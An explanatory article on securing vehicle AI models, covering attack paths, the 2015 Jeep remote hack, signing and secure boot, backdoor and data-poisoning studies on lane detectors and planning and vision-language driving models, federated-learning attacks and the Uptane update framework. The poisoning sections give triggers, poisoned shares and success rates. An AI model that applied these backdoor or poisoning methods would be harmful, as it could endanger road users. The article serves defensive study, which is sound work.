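# Protecting AI Models and Their Data Against Tampering in Vehicles

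## A car's learned components and how they can be tampered with

A modern car can contain more than a hundred networked computers called electronic control units (ECUs), which run functions such as braking, steering and the door locks. Engineers once wrote all the rules in this software by hand, but some of that software now consists of learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Most are neural networks, which recognise pedestrians and lane markings, estimate distances and, in some cars, compute the path to follow. A neural network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, determine what it computes.

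Tampering means an unauthorised change to such a model, or to its training data, updates, inputs or outputs. Changes in how manufacturers build cars have created more opportunities for it. *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (Sghaier, Hammi and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from one ECU per function to a layout in which a few zonal controllers each serve the sensors and motors in one part of the car, and a powerful central computer coordinates them. Manufacturers then add functions over the air, by sending new software through a wireless link. This approach reduces wiring and duplicated work, but it also concentrates more functions in fewer machines and connects those machines to the outside.

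### From the camera to the steering

*An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (Saito, Hagura and colleagues, 2026) traces camera frames through a production driving computer at the carmaker Sony Honda Mobility. The computer has two main systems on a chip (SoCs), each combining ordinary processors with an AI accelerator, and two more chips that only run neural networks. The cameras deliver a frame every 33 milliseconds, and the lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance, delivers a sweep every 50 milliseconds. A new driving cycle starts every 100 milliseconds.

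Preprocessing first converts the raw sensor readings into the network's input format. One stage of the network extracts features from each camera's picture, and the next combines them with lidar and radar data into a single view of the scene from above. Further software tracks objects and lanes, and adds the traffic signs that the other main chip has recognised. A neural planner then computes a trajectory, which the last software stage outputs as 50 points spaced a tenth of a second apart. A motion controller converts the trajectory into commands, which travel over the car's internal network to the ECUs that turn the wheels and apply the brakes. Small research cars have a shorter chain, and those in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) use a single network to turn camera frames into steering commands.

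An attacker can intervene at every connection in this chain. Spoofing feeds the sensor a false light or radio signal that can pass for a real one. Between the sensor and the network, malicious software can replace the frame or alter the preprocessing. After the planner, it can change the trajectory or forge the steering command.

Attackers could also target timing. The Sony Honda design tags every frame with its exposure time, and the software merges only data with matching tags. When Saito and colleagues ran the system without the mechanism that synchronizes the camera and lidar, some programs overran their allotted time and others stopped before finishing. They were studying an engineering fault, but an attacker who could disturb the clocks might cause the same failure without altering the images.

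The same computer also produces a second trajectory using a more direct neural planner, and a final program compares the two. This comparison gives some protection against an error in one planner but little against a corrupted camera frame, because both planners start from the same fused view of the scene.

### From fleet data to the car's memory

The model reaches the car by a much slower path. Cars on the road record sensor data and send some of it to the manufacturer. People and software label it, marking where each cyclist or kerb is. Engineers train a network on the labelled data, often compress it by quantization (storing its numbers with fewer bits), test it and sign the resulting file. An update server sends the file to the cars, and each car writes it to permanent storage. Every time the car starts, its computer copies the weights into working memory for the accelerator to read.

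In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or alters training examples so that the finished model misbehaves. This may create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Sghaier and colleagues cite work in which poisoning manipulated predictions of vehicle trajectories without knowledge of the model's internals. After training, an attacker might replace the model file before the manufacturer signs it, steal the signing key, send cars an old version with known flaws, overwrite the file in a car's storage or change the weights in memory while the car is driving. Earlier changes reach more cars. A poisoned model goes to the whole fleet, while a change in memory affects one car and usually disappears at the next restart.

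Protecting this path requires checking more than the weights. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recommends that every device have an approved list covering the model, its preprocessing, the software that runs it and the accelerator's configuration. For the data, *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) recommends version records and audit trails from collection through labelling.

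### Tampering, adversarial inputs and random faults

A car may miss a stop sign for three different reasons. Someone may have overwritten part of the weights file, which is tampering. Someone may have put a sticker on the sign designed to make an unaltered network misread it, which makes the camera image an adversarial input. Or a stray particle may have flipped a bit in the memory that holds a weight, with no attacker involved.

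The US standards institute NIST also separates attacks on a model's training from attacks on its inputs. According to the OECD's summary, the taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) has separate classes for poisoning and evasion, the usual technical name for attacks with adversarial inputs. In a car, an attack can involve both input tampering and adversarial inputs, such as when an attacker adds a crafted pattern to a frame after it has left the camera.

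Random faults need separate treatment from tampering because engineers can estimate their probability. Ranjbar and colleagues report that the automotive safety standard ISO 26262 sets a target of 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour for the most critical functions. No such figure applies to an attacker, who picks the most damaging bit and tries again if an attempt fails. The defences also differ, because a simple checksum catches most accidental errors, but an attacker who changes a file can recalculate its checksum.

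### Security goals and attackers

Oesch and colleagues list five goals for a device that runs AI away from a data centre:

- confidentiality: outsiders cannot read the model or the keys that protect it
- integrity: nobody can change the model, its settings or its updates without permission
- correct execution: the device really computes what the model prescribes, at every step between input and output
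- robustness: crafted inputs do not fool the model, and its training data stay protected
- recovery: the operator can keep a compromise from spreading through the fleet and repair the damage

Meeting one goal does not ensure that the others are met. Even if a car keeps its weights in memory that no attacker can read or alter, a crafted image can still fool the network, because the attack does not need to change the weights. An officially released model can pass every integrity check and still contain a backdoor, because the checks confirm only that it is the file the manufacturer approved. However, failing to meet one goal can lead to failing another. Attackers who have copied the weights can take their time working out adversarial images on another computer, and such images often work on other models trained for the same task.

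How much protection a goal needs depends on the attacker. Oesch and colleagues distinguish four profiles:

- **A1, input and query access.** The attacker chooses inputs, such as what stands in front of a sensor, and observes the outputs that the device exposes by design.
- **A2, software control.** The attacker controls an application, a driver or the operating system, outside the protected part of the device.
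- **A3, device capture.** The attacker holds the device and can read its storage, use its debug connections, measure its power use or radio emissions, and try to induce faults.
- **A4, laboratory access.** The attacker can also open the chip's package and probe the circuits.

The person with the sticker fits profile A1. A car's owner or a thief can fit A3 for as long as they have the car. The profiles are not strictly ranked, because software alone can trigger some hardware faults, and holding a device does not automatically give control of its protected part. Oesch and colleagues therefore want every security claim to state the attacker's budget of queries, time, equipment and captured devices. They treat a stolen signing key and a compromised supplier as separate cases.

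### Reach: the 2015 attack on a Jeep

The profiles describe what an attacker can touch, but not from how far away. Carmakers once relied on attackers having to be close to the car. In 2010 university researchers showed that messages injected into a car's internal network could stop the engine and affect the brakes, and critics replied that anyone that close could simply cut a cable. The same groups followed with remote attacks in 2011. In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) then showed in detail how far an attack on an ordinary 2014 Jeep Cherokee could extend.

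They got in through the head unit, the computer behind the dashboard screen. At first they had to be inside the car to plug in a USB stick. Next they got in through a weak service on the car's Wi-Fi, which had a range of about 32 metres. Finally they found that any device on the Sprint mobile network could reach the same service from anywhere in the country, which put more cars within reach. Valasek, in Pittsburgh, connected to the Jeep in St. Louis. One scan found 2,695 vehicles, from which they estimated that 292,000 to 471,000 were vulnerable.

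They told Fiat Chrysler about the exposed service in October 2014 and about the mobile connection in May 2015. A patch came out on 16 July 2015. Eight days later Sprint blocked the traffic and Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. (The conference notice for Miller and Valasek (2025), in *Ten Years After the Jeep Hack*, gives 1.5 million.)

A gateway chip between the Jeep's head unit and its steering should have stopped the two attackers, but it accepted new software without checking its source. One of them writes in *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car* (Miller, 2019) that such a check would have made the work so much harder that they would probably have stopped at the head unit. They attacked the Jeep hundreds of times, and it never sent the manufacturer a report. The attack involved no neural network, but it ended in forged steering and braking messages, the same kind of messages that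 carry out a neural planner's output.

### The tools for checking software and messages

The check that the gateway lacked uses a few standard tools. One is a hash function, which reduces a file of any size to a short value. Nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same value, so comparing a model's hash with the expected one reveals any change, as long as the attacker cannot also replace the expected value.

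The manufacturer computes a digital signature from the file's hash with a private key, and the car checks it with the matching public key, which need not be secret. A valid signature shows who issued the file and that nobody has changed it since.

Signatures are usually too slow for the short messages between ECUs. A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag that the sender computes with a secret key and the receiver checks with the same key. A MAC takes much less computation than a signature, but anyone who extracts the key from one ECU can forge messages to all the others that share it.

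Each of these checks depends on the program that performs it, so the chain must start with a root of trust, a small piece of hardware and unchangeable code. *Automotive HSMs* (Medam and Bruce, 2026) explains that the root of trust in car chips is commonly built around a hardware security module (HSM), an isolated unit that stores keys and performs cryptography without releasing the keys to other software.

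Secure boot extends that trust to the rest of the software. The fixed code checks the signature of the next program before running it, that program checks the one after it, and so on up to the application. Version counters can block old software that still has a valid signature. Medam and Bruce note that carmakers often leave the software unencrypted, so secure boot can stop an altered model from loading without keeping the model secret.

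Attestation is a device's evidence to another party that it is running approved software. Typically, the device hashes its software and signs the result with a protected key, and a server may withhold the model until it has verified the signed hash. Oesch and colleagues caution that attestation shows the device's state at only one moment, so a correct model in storage does not prove that a later computation used it.

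A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects running code by isolating it in a part of the processor that the ordinary operating system cannot read or change. Because a TEE shares hardware with ordinary software and usually relies on a secure boot that starts outside it, Medam and Bruce see it as an addition to an HSM, not a replacement.

### What a car can spare

All these protections need computing time that the driving software also uses. The Sony Honda computer takes an average of 296 milliseconds to get from camera shutter to finished plan, within a budget of 350. That leaves about 54 milliseconds for everything else. The margin is probably smaller in dense traffic, since Saito and colleagues measured in stationary and predefined scenarios.

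In a driving simulator, the model in *SWIFT* (2026) scored 75.6 when its commands took effect after 100 milliseconds, 50.2 after 500 milliseconds and 11.3 after one second. Part of this drop comes from the set-up, in which a one-second delay also limited the model to one decision per second. The Sony Honda design avoids that limit by starting to process a new frame every 100 milliseconds while earlier ones are still in progress.

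Published model speeds can understate the total delay when they count only the model's own computation. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a large driving model on a real vehicle that met a 1.2-second deadline by that measure, but took 1.5 seconds from camera frame to finished plan. Checks on the model's inputs and outputs add further delay that such speeds don't include.

Memory and processing power are also limited. Each main chip in the Sony Honda computer has 24 gigabytes of memory, which its processors and accelerator share among more than 50 programs. In an earlier layout, one chip ran so close to capacity that the engineers had to move the planner to the other. Using power also produces heat. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) points out that small AI devices often sit in sealed cases without fans, where constant software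 monitoring is hard to sustain. Battery life matters less in a car than in a wearable device, but any sealed control unit has to get rid of its heat.

Price is another constraint, because manufacturers build ECUs in such large numbers that a little extra chip area in each one adds up. Medam and Bruce describe security modules with limited memory and a fixed number of key slots. These modules have to last for the 10 to 20 years that a car stays in use. That gives attackers plenty of time to take units apart, and cryptography may move to larger keys that an old module cannot hold. Vehicle regulations also impose legal duties.

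### Security co-design

Security co-design means choosing the hardware, software, model and protections together, within shared limits on time, memory, power and cost. Ranjbar and colleagues call this cross-layer design. They first apply it to random faults, arguing that guarding against them in one layer alone, such as the hardware, takes too much power, chip area and time for most embedded systems, and that dividing the work between hardware, system software and application takes less. For security, they want engineers to weigh protection against deadlines and physical safety from the start.

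Their treatment of neural networks shows how to make this exact. Let 𝓡ₖ be the set of all states (position, speed, heading) that the car could be in at step *k*, given the possible errors of its networks, and let 𝓧 be the set of safe states. A design *θ* is acceptable if

𝓡ₖ(*θ*) ⊆ 𝓧 for every *k*,

and the engineers look for the cheapest design that passes. On a simulated racing car, this meant larger networks for the quantities that mattered most to safety, such as sideways position, and smaller ones elsewhere. The car kept closer to its intended path than with a larger but badly divided computing budget.

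Ranjbar and colleagues suggest applying the same test to attacks. A car might authenticate only some of its messages, chosen so that an attacker who forges the rest can make it drive worse but cannot push it out of the safe set. They present this as a problem to solve, and the protection would depend on how accurately the car is modeled. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026), which covers language models on small devices, similarly recommends focusing protection on sensitive operations instead of protecting every part of the model equally. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) reports an accelerator that checks the integrity of its data with negligible loss of speed.

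Protection added to a finished design has to fit into a few spare milliseconds and the remaining key storage, and it has to work with start-up code that can no longer be changed. Such additions sometimes work; Miller recounts that Tesla added signature checks to its gateway after researchers at Keen Security Lab reprogrammed it in 2016. But the check that would have hindered the Jeep attack was easy to plan for. A gateway needs to verify new software only when someone reprograms it, so the check takes no processing time while the car is driving.

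## Poisoned training data in driving models

Since integrity checks cannot catch a poisoned model, engineers have to guard against poisoning earlier, while they collect and label the data and test the model. Most of these defences use none of the car's computing power because they run on the manufacturer's computers before installation.

### From the fleet to the training set

One camera can record more than 100,000 frames an hour, and a car has several. Mobile connections cannot carry all of that, so software in the car keeps short clips, typically from moments such as hard braking or a driver taking over. Engineers then choose the clips that fill gaps in their existing data. In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Garg, Jönsson and colleagues (2024) started with a public dataset of about 100,000 selected frames from 14 European countries and kept about 80,000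 after dropping incomplete and faulty ones.

Software labelled those frames for the task by using recorded positions to turn the path the car drove next into 17 points. These points served as the correct answer for each frame. Anyone who falsified the position record would have changed the labels without altering the frames themselves.

Other labels come from larger models. In *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) used vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, to describe the traffic signs in 650 images, and then checked the answers by hand. For their simulated attack, they had a language model rewrite those answers, so automated tools can reduce the work of poisoning data as well as labelling it.

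Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe attackers who inject examples, delete them, change their labels or intercept them during collection. Different people have the opportunity at each step:

- recording: a car's owner, malware in the car, or someone who places an object where fleet cars will film it
- selection: anyone who can change the rules for keeping clips, for example to drop most scenes with cyclists
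- labelling: a contractor's employee, or the supplier of a labelling model
- storage and training: an insider or intruder with write access, or the publisher of a dataset or pretrained network that the manufacturer downloads

Yuan and colleagues assume an attacker who trains a backdoored sign detector and uploads it to a public platform. A manufacturer that builds on such a detector never receives the poisoned images, so it can inspect only the detector itself.

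### Mud on the road as a trigger

The idea of a training-time backdoor dates from BadNets, a 2017 paper on image recognition. Its best-known example is a sign detector that usually works but classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign when a particular sticker is on it.

Liao, Cao and colleagues, some of whom work at the Chinese carmaker Changan, tried a less conspicuous trigger in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025). They poisoned 10% of the roughly 88,000 training images in a dataset. In each poisoned image, an image generator painted a little brown mud on the road, inside a 40-by-40-pixel square in a picture 1,640 pixels wide. They also changed the image's label, for example by moving every lane marking 60 pixels to one side. They then trained several lane detectors in the usual way.

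A poisoned version of the lane detector LaneATT placed 74.2% of lane points within 20 pixels of the truth on clean images, compared with 75.0% for a version trained on clean data. An engineer could easily mistake so small a drop for normal variation between training runs. When mud appeared in the test images, the poisoned version also put 74.2% of the points where the attacker wanted them. Versions trained to rotate the lanes or make them disappear succeeded 73% and 82% of the time, respectively. Another detector, ADNet, resisted better, with an average attack success rate of 66.5% and a clean accuracy of 82.4%.

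For a physical test, the team placed traffic cones on closed roads and took 100 photographs by day and night. The success rate fell to 57%. Nobody drove a car with the poisoned detector, so the experiment does not show whether the error would last long enough to move a vehicle out of its lane.

The attacker in this experiment could edit the training set and knew which detector the victim would use. A labelling contractor or dataset publisher could more plausibly alter 8,800 images than a single car owner could. But Han, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, had needed only 20 to 100 poisoned images out of 3,626. With traffic cones as the trigger, the poisoned detectors misjudged the direction of the road by 16 to 26 degrees on average. They also tested their attacks on a Baidu Apollo car and a small ground robot. The robot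 mistook a right-hand bend for a left-hand one, turned, and hit the trees beside the road.

### Backdoors in models that plan

Researchers have also planted backdoors in models that do more of the driving than a lane detector, which only supplies information to a planner. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) attacks a video model that takes four camera frames and predicts the next four. A second network plans the car's path from the video model's internal representation of the predicted frames.

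In the poisoned clips, an oncoming delivery rider in a yellow helmet appears in the first four frames. The next four are the unaltered originals, which contain no rider. The model learns to predict that this rider will disappear, so the planner, which the researchers trained only on clean data, continues towards the rider. It did so in 86.2% of the triggered tests, compared with 12.5% for a model without the backdoor.

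*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor in a vision-language driving model that responds only when there is graffiti on a wall and the question has been translated out of the usual language, for example from English into Chinese. A tester who tries either one alone sees nothing unusual. Yuan and colleagues' trigger is ink that shows only under ultraviolet light, applied to a traffic sign.

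| Study | Trigger | Share poisoned | Attack result | Effect on clean performance | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | mud or cone on the road | 10% | 73–82% success (LaneATT, mud) | accuracy 75.0% to 74.2% | photographs on closed roads |
| Han and colleagues | traffic cones | 0.6–2.8% | direction wrong by 16–26° | almost none | ground robot and test car |
| Yuan and colleagues | ultraviolet ink on a sign | attacker controls training | 94–100% success | detector precision down 0.14% | photographs from 5 metres |
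| Wang and colleagues | graffiti and a translated question | 2.5–10% | 90% success on average (larger model) | most scores rose | none |
| Shuai and colleagues | delivery rider | 5% | 86.2% success | path error fell slightly | none |

The attack results are not comparable across rows because each team counted success differently. The results on clean data are more similar, and all five models would probably have passed an ordinary accuracy test.

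Vision-language-action models turn images and a verbal instruction directly into movements. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports a backdoor that takes over a whole sequence of movements with only 1% of the data poisoned. The models it studied were for robotic manipulation, not driving.

### Provenance records and filters

A provenance record lists where each clip came from and who has changed it since. The car can hash each clip while recording and sign the hash with a key in its hardware security module. Each labelling tool adds its own signed entry, and the manufacturer then signs a list of all the hashes in the dataset. At 32 bytes per hash, the list for a million frames takes 32 megabytes. Before training, software recomputes the hashes and rejects any file that doesn't match.

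A signed record exposes images that someone swapped, inserted or relabelled outside the approved tools. It does not help against a cone that somebody physically placed on a road, because the car records the cone accurately and signs the recording. A dishonest labeller can also sign wrong labels. But once a reviewer finds a bad frame, they can use the record to find everything else from the same car or labeller.

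Liao and colleagues tested three filters that look for signs of manipulation in the images themselves. The best one caught 59% of images from an older mud attack on the same dataset but only 2.7% of images from their own attack. All three correctly passed more than 90% of clean images, but even a 5% false-alarm rate would leave 50,000 frames to check in a set of a million.

### Auditing a million frames

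Suppose an attacker has poisoned 1,000 of a million frames, or 0.1%. A reviewer who draws 3,000 frames at random has about a 95% chance of drawing at least one poisoned frame, because the probability of missing all of them is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.

The reviewer needs to sample individual frames. If the reviewer watches 100 clips of 30 frames each, and the attacker has poisoned every frame in 0.1% of the clips, the chance of seeing a poisoned clip drops to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%.

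Seeing a poisoned frame helps only if the reviewer recognises it. If that happens with probability *r* for each poisoned frame, the chance of catching at least one is roughly

1 − e^(−3*r*).

Liao and colleagues asked a vision-language model to look for anything odd in 100 poisoned images. It flagged 6% of those with cones and 3% of those with mud. If a reviewer recognises only 3% of poisoned images, the audit's chance of success falls from 95% to about 9%, and raising it back to 95% would take a sample of about 100,000 frames.

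A person who sees the label drawn over the picture should do better, since lane lines 60 pixels away from the paint are easy to notice. But attackers can hide the mismatch from people too. Han and colleagues did this by exploiting the step that shrinks each picture to the network's input size. The full-size picture matches its label, but the shrunken copy shows a different road with the trigger in it. Labelling firms normally inspect the full-size picture, but an audit that displayed the network's exact input would reveal the mismatch.

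*Mirage* (2026), a backdoor attack on lidar models, attaches its trigger to cars in the training scans and leaves every label correct. After training, the same trigger can make the model register a pedestrian or cyclist as a car. Checking the labels would not reveal the attack, so a reviewer would have to notice the trigger itself.

### Testing and repairing the finished model

Engineers can also search the trained network for a trigger. For each class the network can output, the Neural Cleanse method computes the smallest pattern that would make the network assign other images to that class. An unusually small pattern suggests a backdoor. This method suits a sign classifier, which has a fixed list of classes. Han and colleagues point out that it does not suit lane detection, which outputs a set of positions and so has no target class to search for.

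Repairing a suspect network is also difficult. When Liao and colleagues retrained the poisoned LaneATT on clean data for 50 passes, the success rate of the lane-shifting attack fell only from 74% to 64%. Removing 400 of the 512 neurons in one layer cut it to 16%, but accuracy on clean images fell to 21%. A manufacturer that suspects poisoning would do better to find the bad data and train again from an earlier, trusted network.

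Before release, testers can add objects to ordinary scenes and check whether the planned path changes in a way that makes no sense. They cannot try every object, but they may not need the exact trigger. In tests by Shuai and colleagues, the exact trigger caused the false prediction and unsafe path in 86.2% of cases, but a rider dressed in blue also did so in 24.6% and a yellow bicycle in 31.4%. The lower rates are still high enough that a systematic test with many kinds of rider might raise suspicion.

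### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

A manufacturer might test a supplier's data by training a small model on it alone, then add the data to its own collection if the model shows no problems. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that this test can give false reassurance.

In one experiment, the researchers used a small network that reads handwritten digits. They took 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, put a white patch in the corner of each and labelled them all as 7. They then tested whether the patch would also make the network read other digits as 7. After training on the poisoned set, which included correctly labelled examples of those other digits, the network did so in 9.8% of cases. When the researchers added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training set, the rate rose to 60.5%. Without the patch, the network almost never made this mistake.

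Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone are ambiguous. The network cannot tell whether the patch or the kind of digit calls for the answer 7. Clean images of the same digits settle the question, and the patch becomes the trigger. In a simplified mathematical model, the strength of the backdoor on a scale from 0 to 1 is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*a* + *qN*)),

where *P* is the number of poisoned examples, *N* the number of clean ones, and *q* how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* express how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. The matching experiment on a language model gave 0% and 72%.

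Clarke and colleagues tested only small models and no driving task. The effect requires a minimum number of poisoned examples, and when the poisoned share is very low, adding clean data weakens the backdoor. Clarke and colleagues also cite studies in which clean data made no difference or reduced the harm. In practice, the effect means that a carmaker should repeat the tests on the model trained with the full mixture, even if each delivery of data looked harmless on its own.

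### Federated learning

Uploading clips uses bandwidth and can raise privacy problems. In federated learning, the clips stay in the car. A server sends the current model to a group of cars, each car trains it briefly on its own clips, and the cars return only their changes to the weights. The server combines the changes and starts another round. Garg and colleagues name Toyota and Ford among the companies exploring the method.

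If *K* cars send changes *u*₁ to *u*ₖ, plain averaging updates the model by

*u* = (*u*₁ + … + *u*ₖ) / *K*.

When the changes from ten cars are averaged, each counts for a tenth, but plain averaging doesn't limit their size. A malicious car can therefore make its change ten times larger to get the full effect. Robust averaging is meant to prevent this. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values for each weight, a median takes the middle value, and Krum selects the single car's change that is closest to its neighbours.

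These rules limit the damage from crude sabotage. Garg and colleagues simulated 40 cars, four of them malicious, and ten cars took part in each of 30 rounds. When the malicious cars trained the model to be as wrong as possible, its error rose from 3.1 to 250 under plain averaging. The error was 7.6 with the trimmed mean and 3.5 with Krum.

A backdoor is harder to stop. The malicious cars added a red square to 30% of their images and changed the correct path for those images to bend right, but they trained normally on the rest. Their changes to the model therefore resembled those from other cars, and none of the defences tested reliably blocked the backdoor. Checking the model on the server's clean images did not help because the model performed well on them.

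The attacker may need to succeed only once, because the next model the server sends out contains the trigger. In a simulation of this size, each car has a 99.98% chance (1 − 0.75³⁰) of taking part at least once. If a server chose small groups from a real fleet of a million cars, it would pick each car far less often, so an attacker would probably need to control many cars.

Results from other fields show that the protection an aggregation rule gives depends heavily on whether the attacker knows the rule. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) tested a backdoor attack in a federation of four participants. The attack succeeded 94.9% of the time with plain averaging, 49.8% with a trimmed mean or median, and 6.4% with Krum. But in *Bypassing Krum* (2026), an attack designed around Krum reached a 98% success rate with a single malicious participant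 per round.

In *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars to drive on a highway by trial and error. Without an attack, every test run ended without a collision. Under three attacks meant to ruin the model, the collision-free share dropped to between 7% and 14% when the server combined the cars' changes to the model using a median, a trimmed mean or Krum, except that the trimmed mean withstood one attack completely. They assumed an attacker who knows the server's rule and sees every other car's changes, which is more than an attacker would normally learn from one hacked car. Their own method discards changes that differ from the majority, then averages only those near a central one. They report that it outperformed the older rules across thirteen attacks.

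Federated learning also rules out the audit described above, because the manufacturer has no frames to sample. Attestation could show that a car ran the approved training program, but not that its recordings were genuine.

### What the car pays

Audits, filters, trigger searches and retraining add no delay on the road, because the resulting network is the same size and speed as one trained without them. Signing provenance records takes a little computation in the car, but the car can sign a whole clip with one signature and can do so while parked.

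Some checks look for triggers while the car drives. One, called STRIP, overlays other pictures on each camera image and runs the network again on every mixture. If the network's answer stays unusually constant, that suggests a trigger. Several extra runs of a large network could easily use up the 54 milliseconds that the Sony Honda computer has to spare. Against the ultraviolet ink, STRIP lowered the attack's success rate by only 2.9 percentage points.

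Federated learning uses the most resources in the car because it moves part of the training there. The car can train while parked, but it still needs enough memory and power to train a network, not just run one.

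## Uptane and the delivery of model updates

Once a model has passed its tests, the manufacturer has to get it to the cars unaltered. The simplest method is to keep a signing key on the update server and sign each file as it goes out. The server can choose different software for each car, but an intruder who takes over the server can sign anything. Kuppusamy, Delong and Cappos (2018) warned in *Uptane* that a break-in at any part of such a system could compromise many vehicles.

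Uptane is an open framework that limits the damage from an attack by dividing the authority to approve software among several keys and keeping the most important ones off the servers. Engineers at New York University, the University of Michigan and the Southwest Research Institute developed it with US government funding, and the Linux Foundation now hosts it. UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to manage updates securely but does not prescribe this design.

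### Weaknesses outside the car

A recent study suggests that this distrust of servers is justified. Srijita Basu and four colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology examined 413 reported vulnerabilities in automotive software, mostly using records from a US government database for January 2022 to September 2024. Öz (2026) reports in *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* that 36.2% were in external applications, 23.5% in chip systems and embedded software, and 14.8% in telematics, the systems that log and transmit data about the car.

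Basu told gHale (2026), in *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot*, that the share of weaknesses in apps, websites and cloud services had nearly tripled since the previous decade. Some were very basic, such as passwords unchanged since installation. gHale also recalls that in 2024 a badly protected cloud service exposed the movements of about 800,000 electric cars from Volkswagen and its sister brands. The leak let outsiders read data but did not let them change software.

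These figures describe reported flaws, and Nordqvist (2026) cautions in *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* that the figures do not measure a driver's chance of being attacked. About 45% of the flaws had a high severity rating, but only 17 automotive flaws from the period appeared in the US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited.

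### Two repositories and four signing roles

Uptane uses two servers, called repositories. The image repository stores software files, which Uptane calls images. These would include a model's weights file. People manage this repository and might add files every two weeks or every month, so they can sign with offline keys, stored for example on a USB stick in a safe.

The director repository selects the files each car should install. It keeps a private database of the ECUs in every car and writes new instructions whenever a car requests them. Since no person could sign every set of instructions by hand, most of the repository's keys have to be online.

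Each repository has four signing roles. The Uptane deployment guide suggests the following arrangement, where "5 of 8" means that the car accepts a file only if it has signatures from at least five of eight keys.

| Role | What it signs | Director's keys | Image repository's keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | the public keys of all four roles | offline, 5 of 8 | offline, 5 of 8 |
| Targets | names, sizes and hashes of software files | online, one key | offline, 3 of 4 |
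| Snapshot | version numbers of the current targets lists | online, one key | online or offline, 1 of 2 |
| Timestamp | hash and version of the latest snapshot | online, one key | online or offline, 1 of 2 |

Extra online keys would add no protection at the director, because an intruder there could use them all. Every signed list also has an expiry date. The guide suggests expiry after about a year for the root list and about a day for the director's other lists.

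The image repository's targets role can delegate part of its authority, but the director cannot. For example, a brake supplier might be allowed to sign software only for its own brake controllers.

### What the car checks before installing

One ECU, called the primary, talks to the repositories and passes updates to the others, called secondaries. According to the Uptane standard, an update goes roughly as follows:

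1. Each ECU signs a report of the software it is running. The primary combines the reports and sends them to the director.
2. The director checks the reports against its database, works out which files are compatible, and signs a list of what each ECU should install. The list identifies each ECU, for example by its serial number.
3. The primary gets the time from a secure source and checks the signatures, version numbers and expiry dates on the director's lists.
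4. It makes the same checks on the image repository's lists, then confirms that both repositories give the same length and hashes for every file.
5. It downloads the files, stopping at the listed size, and checks their hashes.
6. Each secondary makes its own checks before installing its file, ideally while the car is parked, and reports the result.

The time must come from a source that an attacker cannot easily falsify. Uptane's guide advises against civilian GPS, because attackers often spoof it.

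### Full and partial verification

The primary must carry out all these checks, which Uptane calls full verification. With the suggested thresholds, an update for a supplier's ECU would require nine signature checks even when the root lists have not changed: three for the director, five for the image repository and one for the supplier.

A small controller may have enough time and memory to check only one repository's lists. Under partial verification, it checks the time and the director's targets list, then compares the file's hash with the one in that list. It does not check the image repository's lists.

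The weak controller therefore lacks a second check, so someone who steals the director's targets key and can send messages on the car's internal network can make it install anything. It also lacks a secure way to replace a stolen key, because it does not normally process the root lists that cancel old keys. Uptane's guide recommends bringing such cars to a dealer after a key is stolen.

A central driving computer should be able to perform full verification. The small steering and brake controllers that carry out its decisions are a greater concern, because even a genuine model cannot steer the car safely through a controller running unauthorized software.

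### Which attacks survive which thefts

Uptane's designers considered several ways to misuse correctly signed software. In a rollback attack, the attacker gets the car to install an old version with known flaws. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps sending the car old lists of available software, so it does not learn that a newer version exists. In a mix-and-match attack, the attacker gets the car to install files that are each valid but do not work together.

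An attacker with no keys who controls the car's connection can always block an update. But if they replay old lists to hide that an update exists, the lists soon expire and the car can tell that something is wrong. Stolen keys allow more:

| What the attacker has stolen | ECU with full verification | ECU with partial verification |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | blocked updates, short freeze | blocked updates, short freeze |
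| the director's online keys | long freeze, mix-and-match | any software |
| those keys, the image repository's online keys and a supplier's key | any software on that supplier's ECUs | any software |
| the director's online keys and enough of the image repository's root keys | any software on any ECU | any software |

The table assumes that the attacker can also deliver messages to the ECU in question.

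An attacker with the director's keys can withhold updates by signing a fresh list every day with nothing to install. They can also choose any combination of files that the image repository still offers. A release counter, which Uptane recommends but does not require, prevents them from choosing an old version. Both repositories list the counter for each file, and an ECU rejects a file whose counter is lower than the previous file's. The attacker cannot change the image repository's copy of the counter without that repository's offline keys.

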